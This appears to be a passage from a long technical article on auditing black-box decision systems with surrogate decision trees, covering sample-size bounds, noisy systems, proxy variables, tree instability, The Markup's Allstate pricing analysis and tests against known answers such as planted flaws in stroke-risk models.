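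An auditor who can query the system can test each leaf separately. To show with 95% confidence that disagreement is at most 1% in all five leaves, the auditor can allow each leaf a 1% chance of a misleading result. That takes 461 queries per leaf without a disagreement, or 2,305 in total. This is fewer than the 3,000 random queries, and it covers the small leaves as well as the large ones. The auditor still has to draw the inputs within each leaf from a stated distribution.

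**Testing again after a correction.** An auditor who finds disagreements will want to add them to the data, grow a better tree and test again. Each new test is another opportunity to pass by luck. Neider and Ghosh (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Explanations of Machine Learning Models via Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, automate this cycle for explanations in the form of logical formulas. They keep the overall risk below δ by drawing a new and larger test for every attempt. In attempt $i$, the number of test inputs is

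$$|T_i|=\left\lceil \frac{i\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil.$$

With a test of this size, a formula that is wrong too often passes attempt $i$ with probability at most $\delta/2^i$. Over any number of attempts, these probabilities add up to less than δ. For an error limit of 0.1% and 95% confidence, the first test needs 3,689 inputs, the second 4,383 and the tenth 9,928.

The same schedule would work for trees. Like Langford's bound, it doesn't assume that the explanation can match the system exactly. But the cycle may never end if the permitted formulas are too simple to come within ε of the system, and an auditor who limits the size of the tree faces the same risk. Reusing one test set would require fewer test cases, but after the first correction those cases become training data.

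### A guarantee without a separate test

An auditor who has no fresh queries, or needs them all to grow the tree, can use a different guarantee based on the training cases. It comes from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. TREPAC, described in "Growing the tree", builds on this theory.

The auditor first fixes a finite set $H$ of permitted trees. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, derive the number of examples in three steps:

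1. Call a tree bad if it disagrees with the system on more than a share ε of inputs. The chance that one particular bad tree fits all $m$ random examples is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$.
2. There are at most $|H|$ bad trees, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$.
3. To keep this chance below δ, the auditor needs

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(|H|/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

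If there are at least this many examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every permitted tree that fits all of them has a fidelity of at least 1 − ε.

If a form has 20 yes-or-no fields and every path through a tree asks exactly three questions, the tree has seven questions and eight leaves. Each question is about one of the 20 fields and each leaf gives one of two answers, so there are 20⁷ × 2⁸, or about 328 billion, possible trees, some of which give identical answers. The formula requires about 2,950 examples for a disagreement of at most 1% with 95% confidence.

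The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of $|H|$, so 328 billion candidate trees are manageable. Trees with four questions on every path need about 5,900 examples. Numerical features add many more candidates. If each of the 20 features had 1,000 possible thresholds, trees with three questions on every path would need about 7,800 examples.

Testing the tree on fresh data takes far fewer queries. It reaches the same 1% limit after 300 queries without a disagreement, because it has to rule out chance agreement for one tree instead of 328 billion. The training-set guarantee is worthwhile mainly when data are scarce. Langford compared the two approaches on decision trees, either holding back a fifth of the data for testing or training on all of it. The training-set bound was sometimes tighter on the smaller datasets.

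### When the system is not a permitted tree

The PAC guarantee assumes realizability, meaning that some permitted tree matches the system on every input that can occur. Ozaki and colleagues keep this assumption and acknowledge that it is strong in practice. It already fails for the benefit office's software, which needs four questions on one path, for income, savings, recent moves and age, so no three-question tree can match it. The best three-question tree disagrees with the software on 0.2% of applicants.

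The three steps of the derivation use the assumption only to ensure that a tree with no errors on the sample exists. If the auditor finds a permitted tree that fits all 2,950 examples, the 1% limit holds even if the system is a neural network. But if the system isn't a permitted tree, the auditor may never find one that fits every example. With 2,950 random applicants, the legal tree would make about six errors.

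Langford describes a bound for that situation, the Occam's Razor bound. Before seeing the data, the auditor gives every permitted tree $T$ a weight $P(T)$, and the weights sum to at most 1. The limit on disagreement is the same as for a fresh test, except that $\delta P(T)$ replaces $\delta$. The bound holds for all the trees at once, so it applies to the returned tree however the program found it.

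With equal weights, six disagreements in 2,950 examples limit the legal tree's disagreement rate to about 1.55%. If the auditor had expected a short tree to be enough and given half the total weight to two-question trees, the limit would be about 1%. A fresh test of 2,950 examples with six disagreements would give a limit of 0.4%. All three limits are well above the tree's actual disagreement rate of 0.2%.

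Another option is to compare the tree with the best permitted one. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives a sufficient sample size for this so-called agnostic case:

$$m \ge \frac{2\ln(2|H|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For the three-question trees, that comes to about 604,000 examples. With that many, the auditor gets a tree whose fidelity is within one percentage point of the best in the set, though even the best tree's fidelity could be poor. This requires the program to find the tree with the fewest errors on the sample, which a greedy program may not do.

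**Allowing a few errors.** Ozaki and colleagues extend the PAC formula to trees that make up to $k$ errors on the sample. Their published theorem requires

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{|H|(k+1)}{\delta\,\varepsilon^k}+k.$$

The last inequality in the published proof omits the binomial coefficient $\binom{m}{j}$, the number of ways to choose which $j$ of the $m$ examples are wrong. The coefficient is needed to calculate the chance of exactly $j$ errors, and it appears in the proof's early lines. Omitting it makes bad trees look less likely to pass than they are, which lowers the calculated sample size. The final step then moves $\varepsilon^k$ from the numerator to the denominator, which raises the calculated sample size.

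The formula can therefore overestimate or underestimate the number of examples needed. For the three-question trees with ε = 1% and up to five errors, it gives about 5,440, while calculating the binomial probabilities directly gives about 4,350. For the largest case in Ozaki and colleagues' experiments, with 18 internal nodes, up to 15 errors and ε = 20%, the published figure is 479, while direct calculation with their count of possible trees gives 494. They have since revised the formula, but an auditor doesn't need either version, because a computer can calculate the binomial probabilities in Langford's bound exactly.

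### Systems that vary their answers

We have so far assumed that the system always gives the same answer to the same input. Many systems built on language models do not, which limits how faithful any tree can be to them.

Suppose a system can answer "grant" or "refuse", and on every input it gives its usual answer 97% of the time. A tree always gives the same answer to an input, so it does best by giving the system's usual one. Even then it disagrees with the system 3% of the time. More generally, no tree can exceed

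$$\text{ceiling}=\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\max_y \Pr(y\mid x)\Bigr],$$

the average probability of the most likely answer. *Understanding Machine Learning* calls the rule that always picks this answer the Bayes optimal predictor, and no other rule has a lower error.

Two runs of the system on the same input agree even less often than the best tree agrees with the system. The runs match if both give the usual answer or both give the unusual one, which happens with probability 0.97² + 0.03² = 94.2%. A tree with 96% fidelity therefore predicts the system's next answer better than the system's previous answer to the same input does.

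An auditor can use repeated queries to estimate the ceiling. If two runs agree on a share $a$ of inputs, and only two answers are possible, the ceiling lies between

$$a \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

If repeated runs agree 94.2% of the time, the ceiling on the tree's fidelity is between 94.2% and 97%. The upper figure applies when every input is equally unpredictable, and the lower one when some inputs always get the same answer and the rest get a coin toss. The repeats must be new runs, because a service that stores and returns its earlier answers will look perfectly consistent.

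Varying answers also make rare rules harder to detect. Suppose the benefit office's software gave its usual answer only 97% of the time. The five-leaf tree would have a fidelity of 97.0% and the legal tree 96.8%. In 3,000 single queries, the five-leaf tree would produce about 90 disagreements and the legal tree about 96. Chance alone typically moves either count by about 9, so the two trees would be practically indistinguishable.

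The auditor can reduce this noise by sending each test input several times and comparing the tree with the most common answer. With three repeats, the majority answer differs from the usual one for 0.26% of inputs, which is still more than the 0.2% affected by the hidden rule. With five repeats, the figure falls to 0.026% and the difference between the trees becomes visible, but a test of 3,000 inputs then takes 15,000 queries. This method measures the tree's fidelity to the system's usual answers. Because an applicant gets only one run, the auditor should also report the figure for single answers.

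Langford's bound still holds for single answers from a system that can answer the same input differently each time, because the bound treats each input and its answer as one random pair. The PAC guarantee under realizability does not hold, since no fixed tree can match answers that change. Neider and Ghosh also define the system as a function with one answer per input.

Logged decisions rarely include the same application twice, so an auditor may mistake the effect of a missing field for inconsistency in the software. A missing field also lowers the highest fidelity a tree can reach. If the benefit office's records omit recent moves, no tree fitted to them can exceed 99.8% fidelity. Sending the same complete application twice would show that the software itself is consistent.

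## Reading the tree: question order, stand-in variables and unstable branches

A tree can match a system's answers almost perfectly and still mislead its readers. They may assume that the first question tests the variable that most influences the system's answers, that the system uses every variable in the tree, or that the program would grow the same tree if they ran it again.

### What the first question means

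Suppose an office grants a claim only when conditions A and B both hold. Half of applicants meet A and 60% meet B, independently, so 30% get the money. A greedy program chooses the first question by the Gini impurity that remains after it:

$$\text{A first:}\quad 0.5\,(1-0.6^2-0.4^2)+0.5\times 0=0.24$$

$$\text{B first:}\quad 0.6\,(1-0.5^2-0.5^2)+0.4\times 0=0.30$$

In each line, the first term covers the applicants who meet the condition, and the second covers those who don't, all of whom the office refuses. The program splits on A first because 0.24 is lower. A tree that split on B first would grant and refuse the same claims.

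The same thing happens with other numbers. If a share $g$ of applicants gets the money, and a share $s$ meets one of the required conditions, a question about that condition leaves an impurity of

$$2g\left(1-\frac{g}{s}\right).$$

This is lowest for the smallest $s$, so the condition that the fewest applicants meet comes first, whether or not the conditions are independent. A requirement that nearly everyone meets comes last. If the benefit office also required a valid identity document, and 95% of applicants had one, the question about documents would come after those about income and savings. A tree limited to two questions would leave it out, although nobody could get the money without a document. Wilhelm and Zweig (2024), in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, proved that an attribute that decides the outcome can be at the lowest level of a surrogate tree.

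The order of the questions also depends on the inputs the auditor chooses. Suppose the auditor draws incomes and savings evenly, both up to 20,000. Then 10% of the invented applicants meet the income condition and 50% meet the savings condition, so income comes first. If incomes instead go up to 4,000 and savings up to 100,000, the shares are reversed and savings comes first, even though the software hasn't changed.

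Question order can also suggest the wrong reason for an individual decision. A quarter of the benefit office's real applicants fail both legal conditions. If the tree tests income first, all of them end up in the leaf "income above 2,000: refuse", and a reader may conclude that their savings played no part. If it tests savings first, they seem to have been refused for their savings.

It is safer to read the complete path to each leaf as one rule and ignore the order of its conditions. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (Bertsimas and Digalakis, 2023) represents a tree as a collection of such paths, each with a permitted range for every feature and an answer. In the example with A and B, both trees have the same single path to "grant", but their paths to "refuse" differ because the trees divide the refused applicants differently.

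### Variables that stand in for others

When two variables are strongly correlated, a tree can use one to predict the outputs of a system that uses the other. Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a surrogate may perform almost identically to a black box while using completely different features.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) recounts that the coefficient for race was statistically significant, and that ProPublica concluded COMPAS depends on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, and COMPAS does not seem to be linear. If a linear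 model captures the effect of age badly, the race term can compensate for part of the error. Rudin therefore considers it entirely possible that COMPAS doesn't use race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history.

This shows that ProPublica's conclusion did not follow from its model. COMPAS may still use race, which an outsider can't check directly because the program is proprietary. Claims about results, such as a difference in average scores between two groups, are unaffected because the difference would be the same whichever variables produced it. Rudin suggests calling models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

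A stand-in variable can easily get into a tree. In the benefit office's log of 5,000 decisions, 1,250 applicants qualify, 100 of those recently moved, and the office wrongly refused 10 of the movers. Suppose the log also records who registered with a new doctor, and that 80 of the 100 movers did so and nobody else did. The software doesn't use this information, but if at least 9 of the 10 wrongly refused applicants happen to be among the 80, the question about doctors lowers impurity more than the question about moves. This would happen in about 36% of such logs.

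The resulting tree would refuse qualified applicants under 25 who changed doctor. If 80% of all movers change doctor, it would agree with the software on 99.96% of applicants, so a fidelity test on real cases would hardly reveal the mistake. An auditor who can send queries can test the tree much better by asking about a qualified 23-year-old who moved but kept the same doctor, and another who changed doctor without moving. The office refuses the first and pays the second, the opposite of what the tree predicts.

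Generating queries by drawing each variable separately breaks the links between variables that usually change together. TREPAN generates its inputs this way, which helps here even though it produces unlikely people. If two variables always change together in logged decisions, an auditor can't separate their effects using the logs alone.

Sometimes the system itself relies on a stand-in variable, and a faithful tree should show it. Bastani and colleagues found two examples. In one, their controller for balancing a pole on a cart reacted to the cart's position, although position should make no difference to the right move. The cart always started near the same place in the simulation, so its position was highly correlated with its velocity, and the controller could use either.

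The other example came from the random forest that predicts diabetes risk. For patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree predicted low risk if they also had one of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor in the past year, who might have advised them on reducing their risk. Consistent with this, patients in this group with no previous visit had a higher risk than those with one. The forest showed the same pattern, so the tree described the model correctly, but it would be wrong to conclude that nail infections protect against diabetes.

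### The same answers for different reasons

Fidelity measures how closely the surrogate's outputs match the system's. To compare the reasons behind those outputs, an auditor can change one part of an input and see whether both outputs change in the same way.

In *Surrogate Fidelity* (June 2026), Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues did this with eleven language models, treating each as a possible surrogate for the others. The models' main task was to answer yes-or-no questions about a short text. The researchers measured how strongly each model leaned towards one answer, then removed one sentence at a time and measured how much the leaning changed. They scored agreement between two models by the squared correlation, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

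The median agreement across pairs was 0.718 for the leanings but 0.451 for the effects of removing a sentence. Agreement on the effects of removing single words was lower still, at 0.168. Across seven test settings, agreement on answers exceeded agreement on reasons in 360 of 385 comparisons.

Part of this gap comes from pooling the questions. Two models that usually answer correctly will both lean towards yes when the correct answer is yes and towards no when it is no, which alone produces a high correlation. Among questions whose correct answer was yes, the two medians were much closer, at 0.498 for answers and 0.428 for reasons. Among questions that both models answered correctly, they agreed more on reasons than on answers. The evidence is also indirect for trees, because these were independently built language models and none had been fitted to another's answers. It does show that an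 auditor can't infer agreement on reasons from agreement on answers.

The same comparison works for a decision tree. At the benefit office, suppose the auditor changes only whether an applicant recently moved. The software's answer changes for every qualified applicant under 25, who make up 2.5% of all applicants. The legal tree, which contains only the two official conditions, never reacts. The next table compares it with the tree that asks about doctors:

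| | Legal tree | Tree with the question about doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who get the same answer from tree and software | 99.8% | 99.96% |
| Applicants for whom the tree gets the effect of a move wrong | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Applicants for whom the tree gets the effect of a new doctor wrong | 0% | 2.5% |

The tree with the higher fidelity is less accurate about which inputs the software reacts to, but it is still more useful for finding the wrongful refusals because it identifies most of the people affected.

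An auditor who cannot query the system can still fit several types of surrogate and compare them. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) did this for Schelling's simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated. It ranked the inputs by importance in each surrogate, and the surrogates fell into two groups with different rankings. The paper concludes that most of its explanations described the surrogate rather than the simulation. Agreement between surrogates would be weaker evidence than a query, because surrogates fitted to the same data can all rely on the same stand-in variable.

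### Trees that change from run to run

Bastani and colleagues measured how much their trees varied. They extracted ten trees from the diabetes model, compared every pair, and counted how often the nodes in the same position had the same feature and threshold. They did the same for the older method by Breiman and Shang, which discards sampled inputs that don't satisfy the conditions on a path:

| Samples | Bastani and colleagues' algorithm | Breiman and Shang's method |
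|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Fresh samples at each node clearly help. But even with 20,000 samples, a third of the nodes differed between two trees extracted from the same model. The measure is strict, since it counts two trees as different if they contain the same questions in a different order. The benefit office's tree would score badly because income and savings tie for the first question, so their order could change from one extraction to the next.

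Near ties have the same effect. Among the office's qualified applicants, 8% recently moved and 10% are under 25, so a greedy program should split on recent moves before age. But in about 4% of logs with 1,250 qualified applicants, movers would outnumber applicants under 25 by chance, and the program would split on age first.

Bertsimas and Digalakis attribute instability to the existence of many different trees that predict almost equally well, so that a small change in the data can switch the program from one to another. Leo Breiman called this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give contradictory accounts of one killing. A change near the top of the tree is the most disruptive because it alters which cases reach the questions below.

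**Testing each question.** An auditor who can send unlimited queries can keep sampling until the choice of question settles. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, built this into the growth of the tree. At each node, their program compares the best question with every alternative and estimates the probability $p$ that a fresh sample would prefer the alternative. It adds up these probabilities, and if the total exceeds the permitted risk α, it draws more inputs. The new sample size is roughly

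$$n' = n\left(\frac{z_\alpha}{z_p}\right)^2,$$

where $z_\alpha$ and $z_p$ are the points that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α and $p$. If 1,000 queries leave a 20% chance of a different choice, getting down to 5% takes about 3,800.

Halving the difference between two questions' scores quadruples the number of queries needed to tell which is better, and no number of queries can settle an exact tie. The program would therefore keep comparing income and savings at the benefit office until it reached its sampling limit, then choose whichever had the higher score.

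In a simulation, the three researchers approximated one random forest 100 times with trees of five levels. They got the same structure every time only when they allowed up to a million inputs per node. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of cases, and raising the limit from 10,000 to a million hardly changed that, so high and steady fidelity doesn't show that the structure has settled. On real data from a depression questionnaire with 88 questions, the most common tree appeared in 86 of 100 runs, with up to 500,000 generated cases per question.

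**Testing whole trees.** A later method compares complete trees instead of single questions. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, grow 100 candidate trees from different samples and group those that use the same features in the same positions. They then test whether the best candidate would win again on fresh inputs. If its average error is lower than a rival's by $d$, and the difference between their errors on single inputs has standard deviation σ, the sample must exceed

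$$\frac{2z_\alpha^2\sigma^2}{d^2}.$$

They kept one random forest fixed for each of two medical datasets and extracted a tree with three levels of questions 100 times. The table shows how often the most common structure appeared:

| Data | 1,000 inputs, no test | Testing each question | Testing whole trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast X-rays | 44% | 80% | 100% |
| Breast-cancer cells | 11% | 14% | 94% |

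Without the test, even the first question varied between trees. On the X-ray data, some trees split first on whether the mass had an irregular shape and others on whether it had a clearly defined margin. The method also has a practical depth limit. At seven levels on the cell data, so many trees performed almost equally well that the test no longer produced a stable structure within the limit of 100,000 inputs.

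Stand-in variables probably explain some of the instability in the cell data. The trees mostly used the radius, perimeter or area of the cell nuclei, which measure nearly the same thing. After stabilisation, 94 of 100 trees began with the radius and the other 6 with the perimeter. The result is therefore largely reproducible, but the forest may rely on the perimeter as much as on the radius.

These tests account only for randomness in the choice of inputs. Retraining the forest on new patients could produce a different forest, and Zhou, Xu and Hooker do not account for that variation. An auditor of one fixed system can ignore it until the owner retrains the system.

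**Choosing a stable tree from limited data.** With logged decisions, the auditor can't draw more inputs, but can grow many trees from parts of the log and choose among them. Bertsimas and Digalakis measure the distance between two trees by matching their paths as well as possible. Two paths are close if they permit similar ranges and give the same answer. For a numerical feature, the contribution to the distance is

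$$\frac{|u-u'|+|l-l'|}{2R},$$

where $u$ and $u'$ are the two paths' upper limits, $l$ and $l'$ are their lower limits, and $R$ is the width of the feature's whole range. If one tree caps savings at 10,000 and another at 11,000, and savings range up to 100,000, the difference is only 0.005. The measure by Bastani and colleagues would count those nodes as simply different.

Across six medical case studies, choosing trees with this distance in mind made them 38% more stable on average but reduced their predictive power by 4.6%. Those trees predicted medical outcomes rather than a black box's answers, so the loss may differ for a surrogate. The trade is also risky for an auditor, because the few cases a stabler tree gets wrong could be the ones that matter. The auditor can avoid this problem by reporting how often each question appears across many trees instead of choosing one.

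### How well people read a tree

Bastani and colleagues' study with 46 graduate students, mentioned in "Growing the tree", tested whether people can follow an extracted tree. The students answered five questions about the diabetes model and three about the controller for the pole, using either a tree or a competing set of rules for each question. In one question, they had to identify which group of patients a stop-smoking programme should target to reduce diabetes risk. The researchers randomised the order of the models and told the students to skip any question they couldn't answer within a minute or two.

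On the diabetes model, the students answered more accurately with the tree than with the rule list (p = 0.02), although the tree was much larger. They struggled with the list mainly because each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed. For the controller, the difference between the tree and the alternative was not significant.

The researchers also checked whether a correct reading of the tree gave a correct statement about the black box. For the diabetes model, they could check four of the five questions. The tree's answers matched the black box on all four, and the rule list's matched on three. All the answers about the controller matched. These results are encouraging but cover only a handful of questions about broad groups of cases. The study also did not ask the students which variable mattered most or whether the model used the variables they saw, and someone who follows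 every branch correctly can still get those questions wrong.

### Allstate's price plan for Maryland

The Markup (2020), a technology news organisation, used a surrogate tree in an investigation of car insurance with Consumer Reports. In 2013, the insurer Allstate asked regulators in Maryland to approve a new pricing plan. Its new model of customers' risk gave each customer what The Markup called an ideal price. Many of these prices were far from what customers were paying, so Allstate proposed to move customers' prices towards them gradually. An algorithm would decide how far each price moved, partly by predicting how customers would react to a change.

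After the regulators asked for more information, the public filing included the current, ideal and proposed prices for 92,792 policies. The Markup could not inspect or query the algorithm, but it had the algorithm's output for almost every customer in the state.

It first fitted a linear formula to the proposed prices. The fit was excellent, with an adjusted R² of 0.994, but a plot of the remaining errors revealed the most important pattern in the data, which R² alone did not show. A separate cluster of customers would see their prices rise by 9.5% to 20%. Everyone else due an increase would pay at most about 5% more, and no discount exceeded half a percent.

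The Markup then sorted the policies into three classes: a decrease or no change (52.5%), a small increase (45.5%) and a large increase (2%). It fitted a tree of depth three to 80% of the policies and tested it on the other 18,544. The candidate variables included the current price, the gap between the current and ideal prices, and the age and gender of the oldest driver. The test gave these results:

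| Tree's prediction | Actual decrease or no change | Actual small increase | Actual large increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease or no change | 9,730 | 31 | 0 |
| Small increase | 10 | 8,400 | 10 |
| Large increase | 0 | 7 | 356 |

The tree classified 18,486 policies correctly, or 99.69%. Large increases are so rare that this figure is a poor measure of how well the tree identifies them. If the tree had labelled all its predicted large increases as small, it would still have scored 97.8%. Recall and precision are more informative. Recall is the share of actual large increases that the tree identified, which was 356 of 366, or 97.3%. Precision is the share of its predicted large increases that were real, which was 356 of 363, or 98.1%. Both are high, so the tree did learn to identify this small group.

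According to The Markup, customers faced a large increase if they were already paying more than $1,883.97 for six months and their ideal price was at least $381 above their current price. The Markup called these customers a "suckers list" of big spenders.

**The thresholds are approximate.** The $1,883.97 threshold is the lowest current price of anyone in the large-increase group, rather than a rule in Allstate's algorithm. The Markup acknowledged that the borders were fuzzy, since 200 policies met both conditions but would have gone up by only about 5%. Of these, 128 had current prices within about $100 of the threshold. The other 72 had higher prices and would have gone up by $381 to $609.

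One of the 200 appears in The Markup's own news story, which compares two 42-year-old women in Baltimore County who were both due increases of about $1,166. One was paying $3,610.58 and would have paid $706 more. The other was paying $1,885.32, just $1.35 above the threshold, and would have paid only $86 more. The story correctly presents her as a customer with a much cheaper policy, but by the two published conditions she should have had a large increase.

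The tree probably used somewhat higher cut-offs than the published $1,883.97 and $381. A random fifth of the policies should contain about 40 of the 200 exceptions. With exactly the published cut-offs, the tree would have wrongly predicted a large increase for all of them, but it made only 7 such errors. Higher cut-offs would also explain why it missed 10 real large increases.

**The data on individual customers contained only a few of the algorithm's inputs.** The filing lists 38 inputs for a model of whether customers would renew and 18 for a model of whether they would leave during a policy period, including an insurance score, the number of vehicles, the payment method and earlier price changes. A household with three cars and several drivers tends to pay more, so the current price could partly be standing in for household size. The current price is on both lists, so the algorithm plausibly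 used it directly, but the tree can't distinguish between these possibilities. One of the missing inputs might also explain the 200 exceptions.

This mattered little for the regulators' purposes. They objected that Allstate would not treat customers with similar risks equally, and the proposed prices show that directly. A claim that Allstate had programmed the algorithm to pick out people with high bills would need more evidence than the tree provides.

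**A variable can matter without appearing in the rule.** The two conditions use only prices, but when The Markup compared groups directly, it found that men, customers aged 41 to 62, and people in areas where more than 75% of residents were "nonwhite" were overrepresented among the large increases. It thought the age difference was probably due to the higher prices that middle-aged customers were already paying. Once a tree has split on price, splitting on age may add nothing, so a variable's absence from the tree isn't evidence that a group was unaffected.

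The plan never took effect in Maryland. Regulators sent a letter of disapproval in May 2014, while Allstate maintained that it had withdrawn the filing. The company declined to answer detailed questions and raised no specific objection to the statistical analysis, but called the reporting misleading because the plan was never used. The Markup found similar models in Allstate's filings in at least ten other states but couldn't determine whether they worked the same way, because only the Maryland filing contained prices for individual customers.

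Investigators with more access could make a different kind of claim. The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 billion* (2022) describes testimony by an actuary at California's insurance department, who drew on internal documents and employee depositions. He alleged that Allstate had given very experienced drivers, who are unlikely to shop around, smaller discounts than its costs justified. Allstate denied that it had ever taken customers' willingness to pay into account in California.

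## Tests in which the right answer was known

The benefit office is invented, so anyone can check a tree against the office's hidden rule. With real systems, an auditor usually can't tell whether a surrogate matches the true logic or only gives the same answers. A few researchers have been able to tell by using a formula they already knew, relying on what an owner had disclosed, planting faults themselves, or predicting a failure from the surrogate and then testing the system for it.

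### Recovering known weights and variables

In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) used only existing records and sent no queries. Each record contained a person's details, the risk score a system had given them, and what later happened. They fitted a surrogate to the scores and a second model of the same type to the outcomes. Where the two models differ, the system's scores may be inconsistent with the outcomes.

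They did not use trees because they had to compare the two models, and they saw no obvious way to compare two decision trees, which may ask different questions in a different order. The distance that Bertsimas and Digalakis later proposed gives a single number, which doesn't identify the feature responsible. Tan and colleagues chose additive models instead:

$$\text{score} \approx h_0 + \sum_i h_i(x_i) + \sum_{i,j} h_{ij}(x_i,x_j).$$

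Here $h_i$ is a curve showing the contribution of feature $i$, and the optional terms $h_{ij}$ cover pairs of features. An auditor can compare two such models one feature at a time by subtracting one model's curve from the other's.

The first test used a score that Goel, Rao and Shroff had proposed in 2016 for predicting whether a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. The score adds 3 points if a suspicious object was the main reason for the stop, 1 point if the officer also saw criminal activity, and 1 point for a bulge in the clothing. Tan and colleagues calculated it for 126,457 stops, each with 40 recorded features, then fitted the surrogate to the results. The surrogate recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave the other 37 features a weight of 0. This was about the easiest case possible, because the score is a simple sum without noise and the surrogate is also a sum.

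A tree could also reproduce this score exactly, but it would be harder to read. Each of the three features always changes the score, so every path must test all three, and the tree needs eight leaves. The reader would have to compare leaves to work out the weights. With ten such features, the tree would need 1,024 leaves.

The second, harder test used data that the Chicago Police Department had published behind a score for a person's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The department said the score used eight of the 16 features in the data, and its statement was the only evidence of the right answer. Tan and colleagues gave the surrogate all 16 features, and it assigned importance to those eight and none to the others, which included race and sex. The unused features did help to predict actual shootings, so a surrogate might have picked them up as stand-ins. The surrogate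 identified the right features even though it matched the score imperfectly, with a typical error of 17.2 points on a scale of 0 to 500, compared with 14.0 for a random forest.

The right answer is more certain in a simulation. *Function Trees* (2024) used a known formula to generate data, then trained a model made of many small trees on that data. The surrogate fitted to the model's outputs was a function tree, which represents a function as a tree of simpler ones. It showed all of the formula's effects, including those that depend on combinations of variables.

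The best method for matching a system's answers may not be the best for identifying the variables it uses. In 11 simulations, *Interpreting Random Forests* recorded which variables had real effects and which were noise. In classification tasks, MRT came closest to the forest's own use of variables, but it is one of the three methods that an outside auditor can't use. The methods that best matched the forest's predictions did not necessarily do well on this measure.

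### A test for missing inputs

Tan and colleagues also devised a test for records that lack an input the system used. Suppose a lender's system scores people partly on their debts, but the auditor's records leave debts out. The surrogate will do badly on people with unusual debts. So will the model that predicts who defaults, because debts affect defaults as well. The test therefore measures whether the two errors,

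$$\lVert \hat S - S\rVert_E \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert \hat O - O\rVert_E,$$

tend to be large for the same people. $S$ is the system's score, $O$ is the true outcome, the hats mark the two models' predictions, and $E$ is the chosen measure of error. A clear positive correlation suggests that something important is missing.

Tan and colleagues ran the test on four scores, including the loan grades of the online lender Lending Club:

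| Score | 95% interval for the correlation |
|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.10 to 0.13 |
| Lending Club | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| Stop-and-frisk | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Chicago police | 0.00 to 0.01 |

The result for stop-and-frisk is correct, since the records contain everything that score uses. The Chicago result is also correct if the department's statement is accurate. But these cases only show that the test doesn't report a missing input when nothing is missing. Tan and colleagues did not remove a known input to see whether the test would detect its absence.

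For COMPAS, the correlation is weak but clearly above zero. None of the surrogates, including a random forest, had a typical error below 2 points on the 1-to-10 scale. Training on another 3,000 people lowered the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so a larger sample would probably not have solved the problem. Both findings indicate that ProPublica's data probably lack inputs that COMPAS uses. This strengthens Rudin's objection in "Reading the tree", because a surrogate fitted to those data may attribute the effect of a missing input to race or age.

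The test can detect a missing input only if that input also helps to predict the true outcome. At the benefit office, the true outcome would be whether the applicant qualifies under the law, which does not depend on a recent move. A model given the applicants' incomes and savings would predict it perfectly, leaving no errors to correlate with the surrogate's. The test would therefore miss the absent field, which matters for an audit because the software had no good reason to use it.

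### Flaws planted in stroke models

The test on stroke models by Liu and Yang, mentioned in earlier sections, had a complete answer key for the planted flaws. They trained four kinds of model on data from the International Stroke Trial, which had enrolled 19,435 patients. The models used 25 details recorded at enrolment to predict either death within six months, or death or dependency at six months. That made eight clean models. Liu and Yang then made three copies of each and planted one flaw in every copy:

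- **Under-predicted subgroup.** The model gives too low a risk to patients who meet two or three conditions, such as women who have lost half their field of vision. These groups held 6% to 13% of the patients used for training.
- **Reversed risk factor.** The model treats something harmful, such as drowsiness, as protective.
- **Implausible step.** The predicted risk suddenly jumps or drops at a cut-off, such as an age of 68.

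The models' outputs were log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the bad outcome to the probability of avoiding it. A subgroup or step flaw changed the output by 1.0, which would turn a risk of 50% into 27% or 73%.

Liu and Yang fixed the rules for judging before any run and gave the models random names. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. The prompt described the three kinds of flaw but did not mention that anyone had planted them. Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of those. It either found the flaw in all three runs on a model or missed it in all three, so it succeeded on 23 of the 24 models. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws. They knew which kinds of flaw to look for, and they gave the script a list of established risk factors.

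Astra also reported many other problems, and 60% of the 1,089 checkable reports failed, as mentioned in the first section. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10%. A reported step, for example, passed if the average prediction jumped by at least 0.25 across the cut-off, which would move a risk of 50% to about 56%. Liu and Yang then looked at what the 655 failed reports described:

| What the failed report described | Number |
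|---|---|
| Real on average and at least half the reported size, but below 0.25 | 412 |
| True of at least 5% of patients | 79 |
| Not found in the model | 164 |

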